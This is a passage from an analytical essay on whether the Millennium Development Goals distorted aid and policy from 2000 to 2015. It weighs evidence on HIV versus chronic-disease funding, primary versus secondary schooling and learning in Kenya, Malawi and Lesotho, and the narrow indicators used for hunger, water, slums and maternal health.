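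That is a surprisingly large effect for an HIV programme, since HIV caused only about 5 per cent of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003. The recipient countries started with much higher death rates and lower vaccine coverage, so they had more room to improve. The models adjust for other donors' health spending in 2004 but not for its growth afterwards, and some of that money paid for vaccines. In the adjusted models, coverage of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose by 9 to 10 percentage points in the third of recipients that got the least PEPFAR money per head, and by 8 to 9 points in the third that got the most. If PEPFAR had caused these gains, they should have been larger in the countries that got more money, as the falls in child deaths were.

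The AIDS epidemic also makes it harder to measure the effects of HIV money. AIDS fills hospital beds and kills health workers, and donors sent most HIV money to the places with the most AIDS. Researchers who don't fully allow for this can mistake damage done by the disease for an effect of the money. Case and Paxson (2009), in *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, examined the epidemic's effect on antenatal care, births and immunisation in 14 African countries.

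HIV programmes probably took staff from other services in places where staff were very scarce, as Grépin found, but there is no good evidence of general harm. Most of these studies also provide little evidence on what the MDGs left out. Child deaths, maternal deaths and measles vaccination were all on the list, so PEPFAR could have improved all three while care for omitted conditions got worse.

### Chronic disease

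Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and mental illness are a better test, because the MDGs named none of them. Miranda and Patel (2007), in *Mental Health in the Millennium Development Goals*, warned that the targets might lead policy makers to overlook these illnesses. They were responding to Jeffrey and Sonia Sachs, who had defended the omission by arguing that the goals were meant to close the health gap between rich and poor countries. Infections, malnutrition and unsafe childbirth accounted for most of that gap.

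Donors spent little on chronic disease. *Where Have All the Donors Gone?* (Nugent and Feigl, 2010) found that chronic disease received $503 million in 2007, less than 3 per cent of health aid. Donors gave $0.78 for each disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) due to chronic disease in developing countries, compared with $23.90 for each one due to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

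Aid for chronic disease grew quickly. Nugent and Feigl report that it rose 618 per cent between 2001 and 2008, to $686 million. Total health aid only about doubled in those years, based on the annual growth rate of 11.2 per cent in *Spending on health and HIV/AIDS*, a study of 188 countries. Chronic disease's share of health aid therefore grew while the Millennium Development Goals were in force. Its funding was tiny in 2001 and still very small in 2008, which looks more like long-standing indifference than like the goals drawing money away. The goals may have slowed the growth, but nobody has shown that they did.

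Funding for chronic diseases has stayed low. Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. Chronic diseases accounted for 59.5 per cent of the global disease burden but received 2.5 per cent of the aid for specific diseases. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections accounted for 6 per cent of the burden and received 34 per cent of that aid.

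Stürenburg and colleagues caution that such a mismatch may be justified. Donors may reasonably prefer diseases that spread, or treatments that save more lives for the money, and the figures leave out what governments and patients pay themselves. The global burden also includes rich countries, which get no aid. But the gap is so wide that it is hard to explain by cost-effectiveness alone. Needs were also changing. Chronic disease rose from 43 per cent of the global burden in 1990 to 54 per cent in 2010, according to *Recent Shifts in Global Governance*, and a list fixed in 2001 with a baseline of 1990 was poorly suited to keeping up with this change.

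### What else moved the money

HIV funding was already growing fast before the MDGs. In UNFPA's figures it rose by about 42 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998, before the survey widened the category, and by about 35 per cent a year from 2000 to 2008. A high growth rate is harder to sustain as the total grows, so the goals may have helped to keep it up, but the figures show no acceleration for them to explain. Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote the HIV case study for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' project, argues that the HIV campaign influenced the goals more than the goals influenced HIV funding. Activists had already made HIV a global cause, and Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, made sure that it got onto the list. He then used its place there to raise more money.

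US policy also explains part of the pattern. In January 2001, eight months before the UN published the MDGs, President Bush restored a rule that denied US family planning money to foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion. Two years later he proposed PEPFAR, the US programme to fight HIV abroad. The United States supplied 41 per cent of donor governments' population aid in 2007, according to UNFPA, so one administration's preferences could do a lot to raise HIV spending and hold back family planning, even without a UN list. But US policy cannot explain why Britain and other European donors also put more into HIV, or why the social sectors as a whole gained so much.

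Causes competed less for money because total aid was growing. *'Show me the money'* found that US money for HIV rose along with all US health aid, so most of it was probably added to other health aid rather than taken from it. The shares going to reproductive health and health systems still fell. After 2010, total health aid grew by only 1.8 per cent a year, and aid for HIV fell by 1.4 per cent a year up to 2016, although HIV stayed on the MDG list until 2015. Being on the list evidently could not protect a cause's funding once donors lost enthusiasm.

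## 2000–2015: primary enrolment, secondary schooling and learning

Aid figures show how donors responded to the MDGs, and education figures show how governments did. Education also allows the most direct test of crowding out, because the MDGs set a target for completing primary school but none for going on to secondary. The target on equal schooling for girls and boys covered secondary schools, but a country could meet it while enrolling few girls or boys.

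Primary enrolment in developing regions grew faster after 2000. It rose from 80 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2000 and 90 per cent in 2007, then stalled, according to the Global Partnership for Education's *Final assessment of MDG impact on education*. The World Bank's *MDG2 accelerating progress towards universal primary education* gives a completion rate of 91 per cent, unchanged since 2009. Governments may have achieved this growth by holding back secondary schools, or by filling primary schools so full that children learned less.

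### A leader with a threshold to meet

*The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to a political leader. The leader wants to keep as much of a fixed budget as possible but needs enough supporters to stay in office. Spending on primary schools, secondary schools and private favours all helps to win support, and a challenger makes a rival offer. Favours go only to supporters, so holding power through them costs more when a leader answers to many people than when a leader answers to a few. Leaders who answer to many therefore provide more schooling even without a target.

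In the model, the MDG is a reward for reaching a set level of primary schooling. The reward could be aid, approval at home or the leader's own satisfaction. Leaders change nothing if they already provide that much primary schooling or if the threshold is out of reach. All other leaders raise primary schooling exactly to the threshold and cut secondary schooling.

The leader makes this cut even if the budget has not run out. The leader gives supporters only enough to stop them from backing the challenger. Once they have more primary schooling, the leader can keep them with less secondary schooling and fewer favours, which recovers part of the cost of the primary schooling.

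This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that providing primary schooling makes secondary schooling neither cheaper nor more popular, although every secondary pupil has to come from a primary school. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge this link and expect substitution to dominate as long as the link is not too strong, but the model can't determine how strong it is.

In the model, accountability also weakens both effects. A leader who answers to many people already provides more primary schooling, so they need to change less to meet the target and have less reason to cut anything else.

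### Three estimates

Bisbee and colleagues tested these predictions on UNESCO enrolment figures for 114 countries from 1980 to 2010. They combined secondary and higher education into one figure, which this section calls "secondary", and treated the years from 2000 onwards as the MDG period.

They first examined the yearly growth of primary enrolment. A country close to full enrolment has little room to grow, so they converted the rates to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near the top. In the simplest version of the analysis, yearly growth on this scale was 0.069 higher after 2000. This equals about 1.7 extra percentage points a year for a country at half the maximum rate, and about 0.6 for one at 90 per cent of it.

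The gap between the primary and secondary rates was 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points wider after 2000 than the models would otherwise predict, depending on what else each model included.

Bisbee and colleagues then used an error-correction model, which assumes that two quantities keep a stable long-run relationship. Here, the assumption is that primary enrolment tends to return to some multiple of secondary enrolment after departing from it. They estimated this multiple for each country before and after 2000 and found that it rose by 0.080 on average. When they checked countries individually, only about half showed the stable relationship that the method requires, but the results for those countries were similar.

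The table gives the versions that include both measures of accountability. One is a yes-or-no measure of democracy, and the other is an index of transparency based on how much economic data a government publishes. The "change after 2000" is for a non-democracy with a transparency score of zero. The last two columns show how much to add to this change for each extra point of transparency and for being a democracy. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

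| Outcome | Change after 2000 | Per point of transparency | If a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of primary enrolment (log-odds) | +0.084 | −0.023 | −0.034 (n.s.) |
| Yearly growth of secondary enrolment (log-odds) | +0.011 (n.s.) | −0.005 (n.s.) | −0.0004 (n.s.) |
| Gap between primary and secondary (percentage points) | +4.8 | −0.7 (n.s.) | −4.0 |
| Long-run multiple of primary to secondary | +0.145 | −0.026 | −0.023 (n.s.) |

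### Slower growth or a fall?

The second row matters most for the claim that secondary schooling suffered. If governments had cut it, its growth should have fallen after 2000. The estimate is positive in all five versions that Bisbee and colleagues ran, though it is clearly different from zero only in the simplest. Their table does not show the decline in secondary enrolment that they say, at one point, came with the rise in primary enrolment.

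The plain averages also show no general fall in enrolment. Between the years before 2000 and the years after, the average secondary rate rose from 59 to 72 per cent and the primary rate from 96 to 103 per cent, so the gap between them narrowed by 7 points. (Rates can pass 100 because some pupils are older or younger than the official age.) In countries with incomes of $1,000 a head or less in 2000, secondary enrolment rose from 32 to 43 per cent and primary from 81 to 96, so the gap widened by 3 points. In the regressions, a wider gap means one wider than each country's earlier trend and circumstances would suggest.

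This is relative neglect, which Bisbee and colleagues interpret in their conclusion as crowding out. Their estimate for secondary growth is too imprecise to rule out a modest slowdown, but a surge in primary enrolment alone would also widen the gap and raise the long-run multiple.

Bisbee and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Their estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, such as the Education for All conference in Dakar that April, where governments made separate, broader promises about schooling. African governments had begun to abolish primary school fees before the MDGs existed, starting with Malawi in 1994 and Uganda in 1997.

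Another weakness is that UNESCO's figures have many gaps, which Bisbee and colleagues filled with statistical estimates after dropping countries with fewer than ten years of data. Their first two analyses each have 4,950 observations, which is 165 countries over 30 years, so these analyses seem to include countries that were reportedly dropped. Governments that publish little data score low on the transparency index and probably also have the most gaps in their enrolment figures. The effect of the MDGs may therefore look largest in the countries with the worst data.

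### Accountability and aid

When Bisbee and colleagues included transparency and democracy in the model separately, each weakened the rise in primary growth, the widening of the gap and the rise in the long-run multiple. When they included both, only transparency had a clear effect on primary growth and the multiple, and only democracy had a clear effect on the gap. The two measures overlap, since democracies tend to publish more, and the data are not enough to tell which of them matters.

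Accountability may also be a proxy for wealth. Transparency scores averaged 2.0 after 2000 across all countries but only 0.6 in the poorest group. Richer countries already had most of their children in primary school, so they would have responded little to the target regardless of how their leaders held power. The log-odds scale only partly corrects for this.

If accountability has the effect that Bisbee and colleagues describe, the governments that respond most to a target are those under the least pressure at home to provide schools. Those governments are also the most free to cut whatever the target omits, which leaves anyone setting a target with an awkward choice.

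Donors' money does not seem to explain the rise in enrolment. Aid for primary education in the poorest countries rose from $0.66 to $1.27 per person after 2000, and rose most where enrolment had been low. But Bisbee and colleagues estimated that this aid accounted for only a small fraction of the rise in enrolment, and they could not distinguish that fraction from zero. They think the goals worked mainly by giving citizens information about their governments' performance, but they infer this from the results on transparency and did not test it directly.

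### When primary pupils move up

Children take several years to reach secondary school from first grade, so expanding primary schooling widens the gap before it can narrow it. Kenya, which had eight primary grades, abolished fees in January 2003. Children who started school that month could not reach secondary school until 2011, and Bisbee and colleagues' data end in 2010.

Lesotho abolished primary fees one grade at a time from 2000, and the first pupils to benefit entered secondary school in 2007. *Long-Term Effects of Free Primary Education on Educational Achievement* (Moshoeshoe, 2023) reports that secondary enrolment grew fastest between 2006 and 2010, although secondary schools still charged fees. The government had expected the extra demand and had built schools and hired teachers, so the number of secondary pupils per teacher fell between 2005 and 2009, to about 24. In Holmstrom and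 Milgrom's terms, primary and secondary schooling were complements here, with a seven-year delay.

Kenya turned to secondary schools sooner, making them free in 2008. Brudevold-Newman (2017), in *The Impacts of Free Secondary Education*, estimated that this added 0.8 years to the average pupil's schooling without lowering test scores. The change came five years after Kenya's primary reform, so the government is unlikely to have permanently sacrificed secondary schooling to expand primary.

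Comparisons with earlier trends are also evidence against a large shift away from everything the target omitted. *Have education goals accelerated progress?* (Lange, 2015) examined the shares of children who ever went to school, completed primary school and completed lower secondary school. Lange concluded that progress sped up greatly among children affected by policies from about 2000. But the main estimate, 34 million additional children, counts those who gained any access to school, so it is of little use for judging how much of the improvement reached secondary level.

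Pre-primary education was not on the MDG list either, yet it grew much faster after 2000. The World Education Blog's *Was education progress faster after Dakar?* (2015), from UNESCO's monitoring team, calculated that enrolment would have reached 40 per cent by 2015 on the trend of the 1990s, and expected it to reach 57 per cent. However, the Dakar promises did include pre-primary education. Governments were working from more than one list, and inclusion in the less famous one may have helped.

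*Rewriting the Education Millennium Development Goal*, published by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued that the last few per cent of children are the most expensive to get into primary school, and that this cost was crowding out secondary and higher education in African budgets. The argument is economically plausible, because a target of 100 per cent leaves a government no point at which it can stop and spend the money elsewhere. But its evidence is that African spending on higher education fell by about 28 per cent in real terms between 1990 and 2002, nearly all of it before the MDGs. Governments had already promised education for all at a conference in Jomtien, Thailand, in 1990. If that promise caused the fall, Bisbee and colleagues would have missed the effect, because their baseline includes the 1990s.

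Whatever the cause, completion of secondary school was still far from universal when the MDGs expired. The World Education Blog's *Key education targets will not be reached by 2030 if recent trends continue* (2015) projected that, on those trends, 76 per cent of young people in low and middle-income countries would complete lower secondary school by 2030 and 50 per cent would complete upper secondary.

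### Learning and who attends

The primary school target included nothing about what children should learn. One of its indicators was literacy among people aged 15 to 24, but that group includes people who left school years earlier or never went, so the figure changes slowly when teaching changes.

Learning was improving very slowly. Beatty and Pritchett (2012), in *From schooling goals to learning goals*, measured developing countries' progress on three international tests and estimated that they would need a century or more to reach the level of OECD countries at the time. They also warned that an overambitious learning target could be counterproductive. If nobody knew how to raise test scores quickly, leaving learning off the list may have done less harm than it appears.

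The more serious charge is that the rush to enrol children made schools worse. Test averages alone cannot show this. Taylor and Spaull (2015), in *Measuring access to learning over a period of increased access to schooling*, list four reasons why scores might fall when enrolment rises. New pupils from poorer homes may score lower, which reduces the average even if nobody else learns less. These pupils may also slow their classmates' learning, schools may have too few teachers and classrooms for the larger intake, and parents who no longer pay fees may monitor the school less closely. Only the last three make schooling worse for children who would have attended anyway.

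### Kenya after 2003

The best evidence on this distinction comes from Kenya. When the country abolished fees, 3,000 new pupils sought places at Olympic Primary in Nairobi, one of its top public schools, which already had about 1,700 pupils. By 2007 the school's average class had about 84 pupils, almost twice as many as before, and its results had declined.

Lucas and Mbiti checked whether this was typical in *Access, Sorting, and Achievement* (2012), using the results of about 5 million pupils who took the exam at the end of primary school between 2000 and 2007. They compared districts where many children had been dropping out, which had the most to gain from free schooling, with districts where few had. They estimate that the reform raised the number of pupils taking the exam by 18 per cent by 2007. The number of teachers in public schools fell by 3 per cent between 2001 and 2004, and the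 reform added more than 7 pupils per teacher in an average district, a 26 per cent increase.

Public schools' average score fell from 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations below the 2000–2007 norm, while private schools' average rose from 0.65 to 0.76 above it. The average for all pupils barely changed. Some of the widening gap reflects a change in which pupils attended each type of school. Public school pupils became less likely to have literate parents in the districts most affected by the reform, and demand for private schools grew in the more unequal districts.

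To find the effect on children who would have finished primary school anyway, Lucas and Mbiti removed about 260,000 of the weakest post-reform results, or 16 per cent. They assumed that the pupils who had stayed on because of free schooling were among the weakest. For the remaining pupils, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.007 standard deviations at the median to a loss of 0.051 near the top, and most of these estimates were not statistically significant. Lucas and Mbiti concluded that the reform was worthwhile because it gave many more children a full primary education with little harm to the others.

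Their estimates probably understate the long-run loss of learning. Every pupil in their data had started school at least three years before fees ended, so none learned to read in an overcrowded first-grade class. As a check, they also pretended that the reform had happened in 2002, when there should have been no effect, and found an apparent gain of 0.095 standard deviations at the median, larger than any of their estimates for the real reform. The two groups of districts were evidently diverging for other reasons, which could have masked a real loss of several hundredths of a standard deviation.

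Other researchers disagree about what caused declines in Kenya's public schools. Filmer (2023), in *Long-Lived Consequences of Rapid Scale-Up?*, reviews a study by Julius Atuhurra that found large declines and linked them to less teacher effort and less community involvement. Filmer also describes work by Tessa Bold and colleagues, who attributed most of the decline to better-off pupils leaving for private schools.

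### Malawi and its neighbours

Malawi abolished school fees in 1994. *Changing patterns of access to basic education in Malawi* reports that many more children have been to school since then, and that as many girls as boys now enrol. Nobody has comparable test results from before the reform, though critics often cite Malawi as a case where free schooling ruined quality. Taylor and Spaull point out that two of these critics, Esme Kadzamira and Pauline Rose, admitted that such results were missing.

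Taylor and Spaull used later tests, taken by sixth-grade pupils in ten countries of southern and eastern Africa in 2000 and 2007. In Malawi, the share who could read and understand a short text rose from 56 to 63 per cent, and the share with basic numeracy rose from 26 to 40 per cent. These figures are too late to show what happened in 1994, but they don't fit the idea that learning kept getting worse while the MDGs were in force.

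Taylor and Spaull also proposed a better measure of a school system, the share of all children who complete sixth grade and can read or do basic arithmetic. They calculated it by multiplying the share of children who complete the grade by the share of sixth-grade pupils who have the skill. If half of all children complete the grade and 90 per cent of them can read, the result is 45 per cent. If 80 per cent complete it some years later and 75 per cent of them can read, the result rises to 60 per cent, even though a smaller share of pupils can read.

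By this measure, all ten countries improved between 2000 and 2007, including Mozambique, where literacy among sixth-grade pupils fell from 94 to 79 per cent. Girls and poor children gained most. The measure is the right one for judging whether expansion was worthwhile, but it would show an improvement even if the children who had always attended were now learning less. Taylor and Spaull do not claim that expansion caused the changes, since economic growth, for example, could improve both enrolment and teaching.

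### Teachers hired in a hurry

Filmer examined teaching separately from who attends school. Using surveys from 2012 to 2016 in Kenya, Madagascar, Mozambique, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda, he compared fourth-grade pupils whose teachers were hired just before fees ended with those whose teachers were hired just after. All the pupils were in school at the same time, 5 to 16 years after the reform, so the arrival of poorer children cannot explain a difference between the two groups unless schools gave the newer teachers weaker classes.

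Pupils of the teachers hired after the reform did worse on average in language and mathematics, though only the language difference was statistically significant. Those teachers also knew less about their subjects. The gaps were large in some countries and negligible in others, and they depended on how many years Filmer included. The two groups of teachers differed little in their qualifications or in how they behaved in class, so it is unclear why their pupils' results differed. This is modest evidence that hurried hiring did lasting damage in some places.

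The damage was not inevitable. A study by Christine Valente, which Filmer reviews, found that the end of fees in Tanzania brought larger classes and less knowledgeable teachers but no clear fall in test scores. Lesotho, which phased in free schooling over seven years, cut the number of primary pupils per teacher from 48 to 34 between 2002 and 2011. Moshoeshoe found that pupils who had free primary schooling there later did better at university, by 2 to 20 percentage points, although only the larger estimate is statistically significant. Few pupils in Lesotho reach university, so this result is weak evidence about the average child.

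### A decline older than the goals

The longest record of school quality comes from *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur, 2022), which covers 87 developing countries. The paper uses household surveys in which interviewers asked adults to read a simple sentence aloud. It measures quality as the expected literacy rate among people with exactly five years of schooling, by year of birth. That rate fell by two to four percentage points a decade for women born between the 1950s and 2000, and by about six for men in a smaller set of countries. Between women born in the 1960s and those born in the 1990s, it fell by more than 10 points in 46 countries and rose by that much in only two. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest drop, about 25 points.

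The study's figures for India have changed since its first version. The Center for Global Development, which published the study, explained that a new survey had cast doubt on an older one. Without the older survey, the figures still show quality declining in India, but more slowly.

Le Nestour and colleagues tested in several ways whether the decline just reflects a wider mix of pupils. They used adult height as a rough guide to childhood health and nutrition. Women born in the 1960s who had gone to school were 0.47 centimetres taller than women in general, but those born in the 1990s were only 0.27 centimetres taller. Schools had become less selective, which would lower average literacy. But women who had been to school were also getting taller in most of the countries with data, so the typical pupil was probably arriving healthier. Allowing for the spread of schooling reduced the estimated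 decline for women from 4.6 points a decade to about 3, and hardly changed it for men. A wider mix of pupils therefore seems to explain only part of the decline.

Le Nestour and colleagues also examined 51 cases in which governments abolished primary school fees, across 27 countries. The share of children reaching fifth grade grew by 0.7 points a year before the reforms and 1.2 afterwards. Quality fell by 0.2 points a year before the reforms, and afterwards by 0.6 for women and 1.1 for men. This trend became significantly worse in 20 cases and better in 3, with no clear change in 27. The researchers write in their introduction that they found no significant break on average, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The reforms changed both who attended and how much money there was for each pupil, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

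Even so, literacy in the whole population rose substantially, because the spread of schooling outweighed the decline in how much pupils learned in five years of it. Most of that decline came before the MDGs. The youngest people in the data were born in the late 1990s and are almost the only ones who started school after 2001, while those born in the 1960s were in primary school in the 1970s. The list omitted a problem that was already decades old. It may also have made the problem worse by encouraging governments to abolish fees faster than they could hire and train teachers, but some of the governments that did so had started before the list existed.

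## 2000–2015: goals narrowed by the way they were measured

The primary school target measured how many children were in school, not what they learned. Other indicators narrowed their goals in the same way, so a government could report success while neglecting much of what a goal was meant to achieve.

### The Power of Numbers project

Most of the research on this problem comes from the Power of Numbers project, a set of 11 case studies that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarised. In each study, specialists examined where a single goal or target came from, how it affected policy and debate, and which indicators would have worked better. They studied the effects worldwide and used individual countries only as illustrations. Most of the studies later appeared in Yamin and Fukuda-Parr's book *The MDGs, Capabilities and Human Rights*.

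This method works well for identifying what an indicator omits, because a specialist can compare the indicator with the goal. It gives much weaker evidence that these omissions changed what people did, because most of the studies had no comparison group.

The project also judged the targets against human rights principles and the broad agendas of the 1990s conferences. Any short list would look poor by that standard, so it is unsurprising that all 11 studies found some diversion of attention. Only the HIV study found that the MDGs helped a broad popular movement, and HIV had no earlier international agenda. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the list disrupted existing programmes on the other subjects. But the difference may also come from the standard they used, since the HIV target could not be compared with an earlier agenda.

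### The knowledge effect

According to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, indicators influence people in two ways. The first is by setting a standard that people can be rewarded for meeting or punished for missing, which is the kind of incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled. The second is the "knowledge effect", in which people come to understand a goal as whatever its indicator measures. This could happen without any reward, since an official who thinks of hunger as a shortage of calories will try to supply calories even if nobody grades the results. Weakening the incentives would therefore not solve the problem.

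The project's main example is gender equality. Gita Sen and Avanti Mukherjee argued that equal schooling came to stand for gender equality as a whole, and that the goal sidelined all but one of the 13 points in the Beijing platform on women's rights. But donors had already reduced gender equality to schooling in their 1996 list, so the indicator was at least partly a result of narrow thinking. To show that it also caused such thinking, researchers would need to compare how officials understood gender equality before and after 2001, preferably including some who did not work with the development goals.

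### Hunger

One target was to halve the proportion of people who suffer from hunger. Its two indicators were the share of people who consumed too few calories and the share of young children who were underweight for their age. In a case study for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' project, she and Amy Orr argued that both indicators mainly reflect calories. The indicators miss other kinds of poor nutrition, and they miss food insecurity, as when a family can usually afford food but goes hungry when prices jump. Fukuda-Parr and Orr suggested tracking children's weight for their height and the volatility of food prices.

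They also argued that the target encouraged quick remedies such as feeding programmes and nutritional supplements. The World Food Summit of 1996 had agreed on a broader approach that included support for small farms, social safety nets and more power for women. The summit had also promised to halve the number of hungry people, not the proportion. Halving the number is harder when the population is growing. If a country's population grows by 40 per cent, halving the proportion reduces the number by only 30 per cent.

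But the hunger target attracted little aid or attention, so the choice of indicator probably did not have a large effect on policy. In the ECDPM essay, Fukuda-Parr also blamed the target for encouraging weight gain and eventually obesity, but cited no evidence.

The underweight indicator is also less narrow than Fukuda-Parr and Orr suggest. *Quantifying Averted Disability-Adjusted Life Years as a Performance Indicator* points out that repeated gut infections can leave a child malnourished and stunted. A child may therefore be underweight because of dirty water.

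### Safe water

The water target was to halve the proportion of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water. When the UN set it, there were hardly any national data on contamination. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, which monitored progress, instead counted the people who used an "improved" source. Piped water, boreholes, rainwater, and protected wells and springs qualified, but open wells, rivers and water carts did not. By this measure the world met the target in 2010, five years early.

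In *Global Access to Safe Water*, Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012) estimated how the count would change if it allowed for contamination. They used tests from 2004 and 2005 of about 1,600 improved sources in each of five countries: Ethiopia, Jordan, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Tajikistan. The share of piped supplies free of faecal bacteria ranged from 77 per cent in Nigeria to 99.9 per cent in Jordan. For other improved sources, it ranged from 34 per cent in Nicaragua to 82 per cent in Tajikistan. Only 44 per cent of the Tajik springs labelled "protected" had enough protection to qualify for that label.

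Onda and colleagues then predicted contamination in other countries from national figures such as income, rainfall and the quality of government. They estimated that 1 billion of the 5.8 billion people who used improved sources were getting contaminated water. Adding them raises the number of people without safe water in 2010 from 783 million to 1.8 billion. A stricter definition also counts clean sources as unsafe if they have three or more hazards, such as broken pipes or a nearby latrine, which raises the number to 3 billion. The table shows the percentage of the world's population without safe water under each definition.

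| Sources that count as unsafe | 1990 | Target for 2015 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| Unimproved or contaminated | 37 | 18 | 28 |
| Unimproved, contaminated or hazardous | 53 | 26 | 47 |

These estimates are rough. Each model is based on only four or five countries, and the 1 billion figure could be from 0.75 to 1.6 billion. Onda and colleagues also had no tests from earlier years, so they assumed that each type of source was as likely to be contaminated in 1990 as in 2004. If supplies had become cleaner since 1990, the world was closer to the target than the table suggests. But a single test can miss contamination that comes and goes.

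*Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the available studies and found that improved sources give some protection but are not reliably clean. According to *Association of Supply Type with Fecal Contamination of Source Water*, WHO and UNICEF had cautioned that their own figures probably overstated the number of people with safe water. The indicator clearly exaggerated progress. Showing whether it also led governments to neglect water quality would require evidence on how they divided their spending between new sources and cleaner water.

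### Slums

Critics allege the most direct harm from the slum target. The ECDPM essay gives no evidence for Fukuda-Parr's claim that governments bulldozed slums to meet it, but other researchers have made a fuller case.

One target was to improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers by 2020, only about a tenth of the estimated total. It carried the much bolder slogan of the programme that had first proposed it, "Cities Without Slums". The planning scholar Marie Huchzermeyer argues in *‘Slum’ Upgrading and ‘Slum’ Eradication under MDG Seven Target Eleven* that several African governments treated the slogan as the target. UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, encouraged this by calling the slogan a target in its statements. The monitoring also left out people whose lives had got worse, for example because a government had demolished their homes.

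The best evidence comes from South Africa. In 2005 the housing minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, presented eradicating slums by 2014 as part of the country's commitment to the MDGs. The province of KwaZulu-Natal passed a law to eliminate slums in 2007, and a provincial minister defended it in court as a way to address the MDGs. UN-Habitat repeatedly praised South Africa's efforts.

South African politicians therefore did use the MDGs to justify clearing slums, but they also had other reasons to clear them. The UN's deadline was 2020, but Huchzermeyer reports that the ruling African National Congress chose 2014 because it marked the end of its second decade in power. Cities also wanted to attract investors, and one provincial minister promised to remove all shacks in time for the 2010 football World Cup. The slogan never took hold in Latin American politics in the same way, which suggests that local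 politics mattered more than the slogan. In *Cities with ‘Slums’* (2011), Huchzermeyer calls South Africa's supposed obligation "invented", which suggests it was more likely a pretext than a mistake.

The link has less independent support than the number of publications suggests. *'Marginalised formalisation'* (Meth, 2020) also traces South Africa's campaign to a misreading of the MDG, but it cites Huchzermeyer for this and quotes a sentence from Huchzermeyer's newspaper article *Uplift slums, don't destroy them* (2007). A comment on the KwaZulu-Natal bill, published by the shack dwellers' movement Abahlali baseMjondolo, says only that the idea "presumably" came from talk of eradication based on the same misreading. Miloon Kothari, a UN expert on housing, wrote in 2008 that there "may have been a misunderstanding".

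Meth also gives a reason for the campaign that is unrelated to the UN. Under apartheid, a shack was often the only way for Black South Africans to settle in a city. The new government wanted to replace the shacks with decent houses, as did many shack dwellers. Durban's government later admitted that it could not eliminate shacks by 2014 and put more emphasis on providing services and upgrading settlements.

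It is also unclear how many people lost their homes because of the target. The most disputed section of the KwaZulu-Natal law would have forced landowners to start eviction proceedings by a date the province set. South Africa's Constitutional Court struck this section down in *Abahlali Basemjondolo Movement SA and Another v Premier* (2009) before the province had issued any notice under it, so the section itself never forced anyone out. In Abuja, Nigeria's capital, housing rights groups estimated that evictions had left more than 800,000 people homeless by 2007, but the authorities there were enforcing the city's own master plan.

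### Maternal and child deaths

In 2001 the maternal health goal had a single target, to reduce the maternal mortality ratio by three-quarters. The ratio is the number of women who die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births. It leaves out women who survive with lasting injuries and most of the reproductive health agenda that governments had agreed on in Cairo.

Many countries also could not measure maternal mortality. Poor countries often fail to record deaths or their causes, and even a good survey finds few maternal deaths. If the true ratio is 400 deaths per 100,000 births, a survey of 10,000 births will find about 40 deaths, and by chance the estimate could easily be from 280 to 520. A health minister could not tell from such an estimate whether last year's policy had worked.

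In the maternal health study for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' project, Alicia Yamin and Vanessa Boulanger argued that the target encouraged spending on ever more sophisticated statistical models of poor data, while the record systems that health services need for planning were often neglected. Because the data were poor, they also doubted some countries' reported progress. They preferred "process" indicators of what health services do, which governments can measure often and for different groups of women.

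But process indicators can also narrow a goal. The MDGs already had one for maternal health, the share of births attended by skilled staff. Yamin and Boulanger themselves complained that funding had gone overwhelmingly to separate programmes, such as those for skilled attendance and vaccines, at the expense of national health systems.

Measles vaccination was one of three indicators for the goal on child mortality, although measles caused only about 4 per cent of deaths among children under five. Elisa Díaz-Martínez and Elizabeth Gibbons, who wrote the project's study of this goal, thought the indicator was inappropriate. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues suggest that the UN may have chosen it because vaccinating against measles is easy.

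This is the weakest of the project's examples. Measles deaths were low partly because so many children had already been vaccinated. The other two indicators, the infant and under-five death rates, included deaths from every cause. The target was to reduce the under-five rate by two-thirds, so a government that eliminated measles and did nothing else would still have missed it by a wide margin.

### National averages and the poorest

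An indicator can measure the right thing without showing who benefits. Suppose a country has five income groups of equal size, and the shares without safe water are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, from richest to poorest, so half the population lacks it. The government can halve that proportion by supplying everyone in the three richest groups, half of those without safe water in the fourth, and nobody in the poorest. This may also be the cheapest way to meet the target, since the poorest people often live farthest from existing pipes.

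The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation, called such partial targets a critical flaw of the MDGs. IIED's *The real issue is universal access to affordable basic services* asks whether world leaders would offer piped water to only one or two children in a family.

Three of the Power of Numbers studies concluded that progress on schooling, child survival and water was uneven and continued to marginalise the poorest. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report these conclusions without figures for different income groups, so "uneven" could mean that the poorest gained less than others, or only that they remained worse off. Similarly, *Quantifying Averted Disability-Adjusted Life Years as a Performance Indicator* reports that large disparities in access to water persisted within countries after the world had met the target, but not whether they had grown.

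Poor children gained more in schooling than others did in the ten African countries that Taylor and Spaull studied. But the schooling target covered every child, so governments had a reason to reach the poor. The water and child survival targets would be a better test, because countries could meet them without helping the poorest.

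## 2000–2015: whether the goals changed outcomes at all

The harms described so far could have happened only if governments and donors acted on the list. Many of the listed outcomes improved faster after 2000, but researchers disagree about how much of that acceleration the MDGs caused, and some think almost none.

### Faster progress in the poorest countries

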